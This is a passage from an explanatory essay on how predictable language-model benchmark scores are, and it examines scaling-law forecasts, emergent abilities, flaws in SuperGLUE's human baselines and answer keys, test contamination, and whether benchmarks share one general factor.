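Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, are more pessimistic. They reviewed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. Small changes in the experiment could also change the result. BoolQ, one of SuperGLUE's tasks, showed no trend in one set of models but a visible trend in another set that covered a wider range of losses.

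It is a little unfair to judge Finnveden's forecasts by the 39% figure. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and they classed S-curves as hard to extrapolate. S-curves are hard to extrapolate from scores near the bottom, but Finnveden already had scores from higher up the curve for most of his tasks.

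Apple researchers have made the best case for predictability by leaving out the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, related accuracy Q directly to compute C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants fitted to each test. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero, much as Finnveden did. On models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used for fitting, the formula's predictions were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. Predicting the loss first and then using it to predict accuracy, as Finnveden had, gave errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points, because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

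This result is impressive, but the conditions were easy. One team trained every model with the same recipe, and even the largest used only about an eighth of GPT-3's compute. Changing the recipe makes prediction much harder. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested S-curves on 66 tasks, using the true loss so that errors could come only from the second step, predicting scores from loss. The average error was 3.6 points, and it was about four times as high for unfamiliar families of models as for a repeat of a familiar training run. A small neural network trained on the histories of other training runs had an average error of 2.0 points.

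Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how high a score developers could get from a given amount of initial training compute after all later training. They analysed thousands of models and estimated the score that only the best 2% at each level of compute exceeded. On four of six benchmarks, that score barely changed from one period to the next. In mathematics it kept rising, so even a forecaster who knew a new model's exact initial compute would have guessed too low.

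This exception matters because the case for fast progress toward transformative AI rests heavily on mathematics and code, where developers have gained most from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Those gains can't be predicted from the compute spent on initial training.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, as with GPT-3's arithmetic. They say that extrapolating the scores of smaller models would not be enough to predict such an ability.

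Schaeffer argued in 2023 that many of these jumps might be a mirage created by the scoring method, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will get about 0.1% of the answers right. At 80% per token it gets 11%, and at 95% it gets 60%. The model improves steadily, but its score seems to jump suddenly. Partial credit would have shown the improvement earlier.

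This can't explain every jump. Du and colleagues found that scores on MMLU and on a set of school mathematics problems were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU, they found the same threshold when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also lists tasks where the jump still appears under a different metric, including a form of arithmetic and some translation.

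Chance may partly explain why benchmark scores sometimes jump suddenly as models grow. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models of different sizes on addition. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers that set their starting point and the order of their data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than any in its training and one that couldn't. The probability of a model being in the successful group mostly rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained only one model of each size might see scores jump suddenly or rise steadily, depending on luck.

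If Zhao and colleagues are right, a forecast for a single ability should give a probability of success rather than a predicted score. Estimating that probability for the largest models would require training several of them, which is too expensive to do just to improve a forecast.

Schaeffer's explanation is also less reassuring than it sounds. Researchers can use a finer measure to see that an ability is coming, but people who use the model usually need the whole answer to be right. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so a model can become useful suddenly even if its ability improves gradually.

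Another response is to fit a more flexible curve. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) propose a formula whose curve looks like several straight lines joined by smooth bends when both axes are logarithmic. It can represent a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise, or a score that falls before it improves. Among the five formulas they compared, theirs extrapolated best on 75% of the language tasks.

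The formula starts with three constants and each bend adds three more, so a curve with one bend has six, which is a lot to estimate from GPT-3's eight models. When a member of the team recommended the formula to Finnveden in 2023, Finnveden worried that his data points were too noisy. Krajewski and colleagues also found that a version with one bend predicted slightly worse than their simpler formula. No formula can locate a bend that lies beyond the data and has left no trace in it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

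### What human forecasters expected

People who forecast benchmark scores usually have to guess how much compute developers will use, what new methods they will find, and how both will affect the scores. Some forecasts have been too high and others too low.

In August 2019 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether a single language model would score at least 90 on SuperGLUE by May 2020 (*By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score*, 2019). 74 forecasters gave this a probability of 85%, but the best systems were still about a point short at the deadline.

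Forecasters were far too cautious in a contest that Planned Obsolescence describes. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked people with strong forecasting records to predict the best scores in June 2022 on MMLU and on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
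| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | 13% | 50% |

The SuperGLUE miss alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 85% should be wrong about one time in seven. The MATH miss is harder to attribute to chance, because the forecasters had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress.

Someone who extends recent progress in a straight line could easily make both errors. By about the time the SuperGLUE question opened, the best score had risen 13 points in under three months. At that rate, the remaining five or so points would have taken five weeks. But scores rise more slowly near the top of a test, where the questions models still get wrong tend to be the hardest or most ambiguous. On MATH, models were at the bottom of the curve, where progress looks slow before it suddenly speeds up.

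New methods then raised the accuracy that models of a given size could reach. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. That was right, but the improvements arrived within 18 months. The 50% came from Google's Minerva, which was PaLM with further training on scientific and mathematical text. Minerva also generated many answers to each problem and gave the most common one. PaLM's average had just matched Finnveden's trend, so the same underlying model fit one forecast and, with these methods, far exceeded another.

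Forecasters can learn from such misses. In mid-2022 Steinhardt predicted the scores for July 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both within the middle half. Spending was harder to predict. In a tournament in late 2022, both subject experts and experienced forecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. In 2023 Cotra thought a training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Someone who knew how scores rise with compute but accepted the tournament's figure would have expected high scores much too late.

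### Why a predictable score can be uninformative

Forecasters can predict the average score across many tests fairly well for a tenfold increase in compute, if developers train the new models in roughly the same way. There is much less evidence that they can do so over Finnveden's full range of five or six orders of magnitude, and forecasts for single tasks can be badly wrong even for small increases in compute.

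The forecasts that work best also concern things that models can already partly do. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before it finished training the model. But it left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The successful prediction it published was for the third-easiest group, where several smaller models solved problems often enough for OpenAI to estimate their success rates. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to scores at least five points above guessing, and Owen found that he needed some existing progress to extrapolate from.

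These precautions are sensible, but they exclude the abilities that matter most for forecasting transformative AI. In 2020 no language model could do original research even occasionally, so forecasters had no rising score from which to predict when one would.

An average score can also hide the lack of a necessary skill. Suppose a job requires a system to be good at ten skills. A system that scores 90 on every skill might be able to do the job, while one that scores 100 on nine and 0 on the tenth can't, though both average 90. The average is easier to forecast because it hides such differences, but an employer would need to know about them.

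Michael expected SuperGLUE scores to keep rising, and they did. His objection to the benchmark never depended on the scores being unpredictable. Even an accurate forecast of a model's score is no guide to what work the model will be able to do.

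## What it meant to beat people on SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE's human score of 89.8, which DeBERTa passed in December 2020, is an estimate based on how often small groups of briefly trained online workers chose the answer in SuperGLUE's key. For some tasks, the estimate uses only 100 questions. How much it meant to beat that score depends on who the workers were and how good the key was.

### Where the human scores came from

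The method came from GLUE. Nangia and Bowman hired workers through an online platform, gave them short instructions for each task and let them practise on 20 questions. Workers had to get at least 65% right to continue, but this was a weak filter because they could look up the correct answers and then change their own. Pay averaged $7.60 an hour for the practice and $17 for the test. For each task, five workers answered each of up to 500 questions, and the majority answer counted as the human answer.

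Nangia and Bowman called the result a conservative estimate, with good reason. On a task about whether sentences are grammatical, their workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in earlier work. On the Quora task, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, the workers got 80.4% right and BERT got 89.3%. But BERT had trained on 364,000 examples, and its accuracy fell to 75.4% when it had only 500. Nangia and Bowman couldn't find simple instructions that matched the Quora labels, so BERT's lead probably came largely from learning what the people who labelled the data meant by "duplicate".

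For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues took the human scores on WiC, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD from earlier papers and measured the other four tasks themselves. They paid workers $23.75 an hour, let them practise on up to 30 questions, and kept those who scored at or above the median. Five workers then answered each of 100 test questions per task, or all 146 for WSC.

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) object in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that people and machines took different tests on most tasks, because systems had to answer every question and people answered only some. People answered about 100 of BoolQ's 3,245 questions and 300 of WiC's 1,400. With so few questions, the human score of 89 on BoolQ has a margin of error of about six points either way, and DeBERTa scored 90.4. Such errors partly cancel across eight tasks, but the human average is still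 uncertain by at least a point, and DeBERTa beat it by 0.1.

On most tasks, the human score comes from a majority vote among annotators. WiC is an exception, since its human score of 80 is the average of individual annotators' scores. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. A majority vote on WiC could therefore have raised the overall human score by as much as 1.75 points and kept people in first place for longer. The real gain would have been smaller, because people tend to make mistakes on the same ambiguous questions.

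Pay varied too. Declerck and colleagues couldn't find out what the MultiRC annotators earned, but they report that the workers on ReCoRD earned $3.60 an hour, and suggest that low pay may have made people less careful.

### Errors in the answer key

Declerck and colleagues also looked for bad questions in the tasks on which people had done suspiciously badly. One MultiRC question asks what changes a moving object's motion. The answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Another question asks how old an art collector was when he died, and the article gives his age as 81. The key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as true and "81" as false. One RTE premise is that few women sit in parliament in most Pacific countries. According to the key, it follows that women are poorly represented in parliament, even though this conclusion isn't limited to the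 Pacific.

A careful reader loses points on questions like these, while a fine-tuned system may have learned the annotators' habits. Declerck and colleagues noticed that the answer in CB is usually "true" if the statement appears word for word in the text, and "false" if it follows a phrase such as "I don't think". They regard many of the "false" labels as mistakes, since not believing something doesn't make it untrue. This complaint is less convincing than the others because CB is about what the speaker believes, but a system could learn the pattern without understanding the speaker.

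To test WiC, they asked 25 people at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen six of its questions. A majority disagreed with the answer key on three of the six. For example, according to the answer key, "fall" has the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but 17 people disagreed and seven agreed. Six questions are far too few to estimate WiC's error rate, but people who work on language should have found them easy if the distinctions were clear.

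Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman. They added that, without fairer tests, nobody could claim that people were still better either.

Their article gives another reason to doubt the leaderboard. ChatGPT, tested without solved examples, scored 64.6 on WiC and 86.8 on BoolQ, while the best specialised systems scored 77.7 and 92.4. Yet people were already using ChatGPT for all kinds of work, while the specialised systems were mostly good at the benchmark. The way the testers worded the questions may explain some of ChatGPT's low scores, such as its 58.0 on COPA, where guessing gets 50 and GPT-3 had scored 92.

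### Disagreement that extra annotators don't remove

An entailment question asks whether a statement, called the hypothesis, follows from a text, called the premise. Dataset builders usually assume that each question has one correct answer and that annotators who disagree with it have made a mistake. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested this assumption on about 500 sentence pairs from five datasets.

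Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed each pair of premise and hypothesis to 50 people, who moved a slider to indicate how likely the hypothesis was to be true. In one pair, the premise is that historical heritage is very much the theme at Ichidani, and the hypothesis is that Ichidani's historical heritage is important. If people differed only through carelessness, their ratings should form a single cluster around the right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single cluster and a mixture of several to some of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had set aside. One cluster was enough for most pairs. But where the two fits differed, the mixture nearly always predicted better, so the ratings set aside were split in the same way as the others. The disagreements also persisted when raters saw more context.

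Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 questions. Most were questions from SNLI and MNLI (also called MultiNLI), two large entailment datasets, on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. In one, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five annotators thought this followed, but 93 of the 100 new ones thought it might or might not be true.

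The majority answer changed on 25% of these contested SNLI questions and 32% of the MNLI ones. To see how well humans could do, the team asked a second group of 100 people to label 200 sampled questions from each set. The table compares this group with RoBERTa on the contested MNLI questions.

| | Agreement with the original key (5 annotators) | Agreement with the new key (100 annotators) |
|---|---|---|
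| Second group of 100 people | 66% | 86% |
| RoBERTa | 67% | 64% |

RoBERTa and the people are level when scored against the original key, but people are 22 points ahead when scored against the better one. This closely matches the noise ceiling Michael described, where a bad key hides a real difference between people and a machine. But it also shows that people don't answer contested questions at random, since a second group mostly reached the same majority answers as the first. A better key can therefore raise the ceiling without the contested questions being dropped.

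These contested questions made up only about 16% of MNLI's development set, so the ceiling affects the overall score much less than the table might suggest. It matters most for high-scoring models. Nie and colleagues found that the models of 2020 got about 90% of questions right where people agreed most and only about 50% where they agreed least. By then, much of the remaining possible improvement on these datasets lay in guessing the majority answer to questions on which people disagreed.

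### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A system can also score well by using clues that have little to do with the question. Some of these clues come from the way people wrote the datasets. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes how SNLI's annotators read a picture's caption and wrote one statement that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. People who do this many times develop habits, such as adding "not" or "nobody" to make a statement false.

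In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. Guessing would have got about a third of the answers right, but the classifier got 67% on SNLI and 53% on MNLI. The premises in SNLI are captions, and the instructions to annotators suggested "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false statement for a caption about two dogs running through a field. Captions usually describe people and animals doing something, so a classifier can learn that a statement about sitting or sleeping is probably false without seeing the caption.

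The following year, Tom McCoy and colleagues tested whether models trained on MNLI assume that a hypothesis is true when its words all appear in the premise. They wrote sentence pairs for which this assumption fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT had scored about 84% on MNLI's own questions, where the assumption usually works. On pairs like this one, it was right less than a fifth of the time, while guessing would have been right half the time.

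In the third experiment, in 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues asked the experts behind ten datasets to make small changes to their test questions, usually so that the correct answer changed. They called the results contrast sets. For example, a statement that two similar dogs are face to face in a picture becomes false if "dogs" is changed to "cats". On BoolQ, one of the ten datasets, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from about 86% to 71%. The largest drop on any dataset was about 25 points.

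Yixin Nie, who led the 100-label study, also led the work on Adversarial NLI (ANLI). People wrote hypotheses until a model got one wrong, and other people then checked the answer. The team did this three times, with stronger models in the later rounds. In one example, the premise was that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, and the model wrongly accepted the hypothesis that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. GPT-3 got about 40% right on the third round, where guessing gets 33%, and its smaller versions did no better than guessing.

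ANLI is the hardest of these tests to interpret. Declerck and colleagues warn that annotators who search for one model's mistakes may concentrate on a few of its weaknesses and overrepresent rare cases. The changes to BoolQ are fairer, because nobody chose them to fool a particular model. The results are also less discouraging. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, but that is still well above chance, so it was partly using clues and partly answering the question.

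### Newer models and leaked questions

Most of these experiments tested models trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples from the dataset in question. Finnveden replied to Michael that a few dozen examples give a model little chance to learn such quirks, which is largely right. A model has to see how SNLI's annotators wrote to learn that "nobody" means "false" in SNLI, and it can hardly learn that from 32 examples. BERT's failure to work out who paid whom is therefore weak evidence about GPT-3 and almost none about the models of 2026.

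But if a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data may include the test questions. Although SuperGLUE keeps its test answers private, it consists of existing datasets, and some other public versions of them divide the questions differently between training and test. A SuperGLUE test question could therefore appear, with its answer, in another version's training set, so Wang and colleagues had to forbid entrants from using other public versions. Entrants in 2019 could easily follow this rule, but a developer that collects text from the whole web can't be sure it has.

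Leaked answers can make an enormous difference. Declerck and colleagues cite a test in which the model BART had to answer factual questions from memory. Its accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. Models also did significantly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) take this as a likely sign that the original problems had leaked, and they think leaks are likely even when developers act in good faith.

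Leaks were probably a minor problem for the scores that Finnveden used in 2020. OpenAI had tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text. A bug left some in, but most scores barely changed when the team excluded questions that might have leaked. Later models are harder to judge because their developers publish much less about their data. Leaks also make forecasts of benchmark scores look better than they are, because leaks push scores up over time whether or not the models improve.

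### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Even a clean test with a perfect answer key could measure the wrong thing. A test's construct validity is how well it supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used statistical estimates or tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

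These figures describe what researchers wrote, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody argued for it. But some tests seem to measure something other than their stated subject. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, a test of social bias. Ranking the models by BBQ accuracy gave results closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests, so a model might do well on BBQ by being good at reasoning. This matters because BBQ is often the only bias test for which companies publish results.

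SuperGLUE has a milder version of the problem because its designers picked from datasets that other researchers had proposed. Bean and colleagues recommend deciding what range of tasks an ability covers, then sampling from that range. Without this step, a score of 90 measures performance on eight datasets and is not a sound basis for estimating how well a system understands English in general.

### Easy questions that current models get wrong

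*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether the old kinds of failure persist. This benchmark has 544 questions meant to be easy for people, in 136 groups of four. Each group contains one original question and three slightly changed versions, much like a contrast set. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them (the answer is four).

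The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then looked at how often a model would get a whole group right four times, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models did this for 86% of the groups on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, for 92%.

About 73% of all the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, often by miscounting objects or misjudging where something was. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions about things that people see easily, also finds consistent weaknesses. More reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues switched Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its consistency rose by 42 points on mathematical and step-by-step tasks but by only three on vision. SuperGLUE contains no pictures, so it could not have revealed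 this weakness.

One of the old shortcuts survives in a new form. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a detail that had changed, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle after someone had altered its key condition. A model can learn to make this mistake from ordinary text, without fine-tuning on a dataset. But such mistakes made up less than 1% of all answers.

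Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the questions aren't typical of what people ask, and the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use. But nearly all the models they tested came out after they had finished collecting questions, so the questions weren't chosen to defeat those particular models.

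The people in the study did worse than the best models on a single try. Four people answered each original question without calculators or other tools, and were right 90.8% of the time. That figure overstates their accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had already dropped every question that fewer than three of the four got right. By the standard that put DeBERTa ahead on SuperGLUE, machines have therefore also beaten people on a test filtered to be easy for people and hard for machines.

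The test also doesn't show that people are more consistent, because nobody asked them to answer all four versions of a question four times. Someone who made random mistakes on 9.2% of questions would get all 16 answers right only about a fifth of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 92% of the groups, although random mistakes at its 2.2% error rate would have let it complete only about 70%. It did better because it mostly fails the same few questions every time. Trying again therefore rarely helps it, whereas a person who miscounts the mugs will often get the right answer by counting again.

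## Whether different tests measure one general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on others, so even a test with a poor answer key can be useful. Epoch AI ranked models by their scores on each of a set of benchmarks and compared the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. These correlations are probably the best reason to treat any single benchmark as evidence about AI in general.

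### How a common factor is extracted

Here are invented scores for six models on three tests:

| Model | Reading | Arithmetic | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 20 | 23.3 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 30 | 26.7 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 40 | 43.3 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 50 | 46.7 |
| E | 60 | 60 | 70 | 63.3 |
| F | 70 | 70 | 60 | 66.7 |

The mean score on every test is 45. Someone who guessed 45 for all 18 scores would be wrong by 15 points on model A's reading and by 25 on its arithmetic. The squares of all 18 errors would add up to 5,250. Guessing each model's own average instead would reduce that sum to 400. One number per model therefore explains 4,850 of the 5,250, or 92% of the variance.

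A plain average works best here because the three tests have the same spread and are equally correlated with one another. With real scores, researchers usually put the tests on a common scale and use a program to find the weights that leave the smallest errors. This is called principal component analysis, and the weighted sum it finds is the first component, or common factor.

The share of variance that one number explains depends partly on how many tests there are. Even if three tests were uncorrelated, one number would explain about a third of the variance, so 50% is unimpressive for three tests but a lot for 40.

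How well the tests agree also depends on how different the models are. Every test in the table puts E and F at the top and A and B at the bottom. But for each of the closer pairs (A and B, C and D, E and F), one test ranks the pair differently from the other two. A single test is therefore a good guide to which models are far ahead, but a poor one for choosing the better of two similar models.

### How much one factor explains

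*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks, which tested knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, among other things. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%.

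Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, though the same compute produced more ability in some families than in others. Ruan and colleagues could therefore put models from many developers on one curve, whereas Finnveden had only eight versions of GPT-3. Using models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tests of agents.

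That supports Finnveden's general approach, because scores on simple tests predicted scores on more practical ones. It gives weaker support for using SuperGLUE, because the team found that programming ability drove the agent scores, and SuperGLUE contains no programming.

Later studies that also find a dominant factor include Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*.

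| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | One factor explains nearly 80% of the variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One factor explains 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor explains 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | One factor explains 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | Two factors explain over 90% |

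These percentages are not strictly comparable, since the methods differ and the last study had only 23% of the possible scores. But they are high compared with those from tests of people's mental abilities, where, as Krakauer notes, one factor typically explains 40% to 60%.

An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and text prediction. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX were the best models at predicting text but were mediocre at comprehension and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes disagreements between such studies to their choice of tests and models, which nobody has sampled representatively.

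### Putting all the tests on one scale

If one number describes a model fairly well, researchers can compare models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use an S-curve like Finnveden's, but relate the score to capability instead of loss:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, a is the slope, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model scores 50%. If an old model and a new one have taken no test in common, a third model that took both tests can link them, because the difference between its two scores indicates how much harder one test is.

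Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. The estimated capabilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Combining tests helps, although capabilities and time horizons both rise over time, and METR's tasks, like those in the benchmarks, can be marked by a program.

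The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method and now covers 41 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index was new, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

GPT-4 scored 126 on this scale in March 2023. The highest score by early August 2026 was 162, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Epoch AI. Three other models scored within 1.5 points of Fable 5, whose score had a margin of error of about three points either way, so the index didn't show which of the four was best. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length before answering. Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a separate combined index, on which OpenAI had the second-best model after it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2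 Sol.

Ho and colleagues also ran simulations to check whether their scale could reveal a sudden acceleration. It usually detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also showed an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. METR's estimate for Anthropic comes from a similar index. METR analysed that index differently, so the 38% figure doesn't apply to its estimate, but the false detections are a reason to want other evidence of a speed-up.

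### What remains after the common factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns that the index misses. In the index's data, the first component explained about half of the variance. The second component, which was barely distinguishable from noise, was high for models that were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Claude.

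Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the dominant first component. There may be one underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or there may be many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

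The difference matters for transformative AI because, if there is one underlying ability, a rising average score is a reason to expect progress on untested jobs too. If developers have to work on each ability separately, models may not improve at an untested job until someone collects the data to train them for it. Developers spend heavily on training environments for particular industries, which suggests that they don't expect general progress to produce every ability they want.

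Krakauer argues that models have become more specialised. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models were introduced. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from four models.

The better evidence of specialisation concerns mathematics. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) compared exam subjects and found that most stayed close to a general trait, while mathematics and physics departed from it most clearly. This makes it harder to generalise from the mathematics results of 2026. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* can't show how far mathematics has pulled ahead, because it scales its mathematics and software indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

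Tests on similar subjects can also differ in how much the tasks within each test have in common. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that one component explains 50.5% of the variance between tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 16.5% in BigCodeBench, although both are programming benchmarks.

### Why the tests might agree

Among children aged 4 to 14, taller children know more words because both height and vocabulary increase with age, but height barely predicts vocabulary among children of the same age. Scores on different benchmarks could be correlated in the same way, because they all increase with model size or compute.

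Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which fell to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters. He concluded that the dominant factor looks like a proxy for size. But a correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, so size can't be the whole explanation. Differences in training data and algorithms, which the number of parameters leaves out, could account for some of the rest. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) similarly found that general ability rose with the number of parameters, with diminishing returns.

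Release dates have a similar effect. Epoch AI warns that METR's measurements cover models from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

Benchmarks can still be useful for forecasting when their scores share a cause. If more compute has improved performance on every task so far, it will probably improve performance on some untested tasks too. But in that case, a forecaster who already knows how much compute developers are using learns little more from the scores.

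Developers also train towards the same tests. If they all work on the ten benchmarks that customers look at, scores on those ten will rise together whether or not the models improve at anything else. Epoch AI accepts that this can inflate its index for some models, and sees some evidence that developers who publish their models' weights train towards benchmarks more aggressively.

All these studies leave out work that is difficult to score, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The Epoch index needs scores between 0 and 1, so it excludes WebDev Arena, which rates models by how often they beat each other. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and that their own selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes what the index measures as a propensity to get high scores across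 benchmarks. Correlations between scored tests cannot show that this propensity extends to work such as persuading a source to talk or deciding what a client really needs.

The pattern may not hold for stronger models either. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* compared 11 methods of predicting a model's full benchmark score from its results on a small part of the benchmark. All became much less accurate for models stronger than those used to fit them, and forecasts of transformative AI are about stronger models.

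### How much one result should change a forecast

The numbers in this example are invented. In 2019, a forecaster gives even odds that there is a path from language models to transformative AI. She thinks SuperGLUE has a 90% chance of being saturated by 2030 if there is a path and an 80% chance if there isn't. Out of 100 imaginary worlds, 50 have a path, and SuperGLUE is saturated in 45 of those 50. It is also saturated in 40 of the 50 without a path. If she learns only that SuperGLUE was saturated, the chance of a path is 45 in 85, or about 53%.

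She learned little from the success because it was likely with or without a path. She would have learned more from a failure. SuperGLUE stays unsaturated in five of the worlds with a path and ten of those without, so the chance of a path would have dropped to 33%.

Ten benchmarks with the same probabilities would raise the chance to about 76% if their results were independent. But they share a common factor, so one benchmark is a good stand-in for the others. The other nine therefore add little information, and the chance may stay close to 53%.

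The date can be more informative than the fact, which is why Finnveden asked about 2022 or 2032. The forecaster might divide up her 90% and 80% like this:

| When SuperGLUE is saturated | Probability if there is a path | Probability if there is none | Chance of a path afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2021 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% |
| 2022–2025 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 2026–2030 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% |
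| Not by 2030 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |

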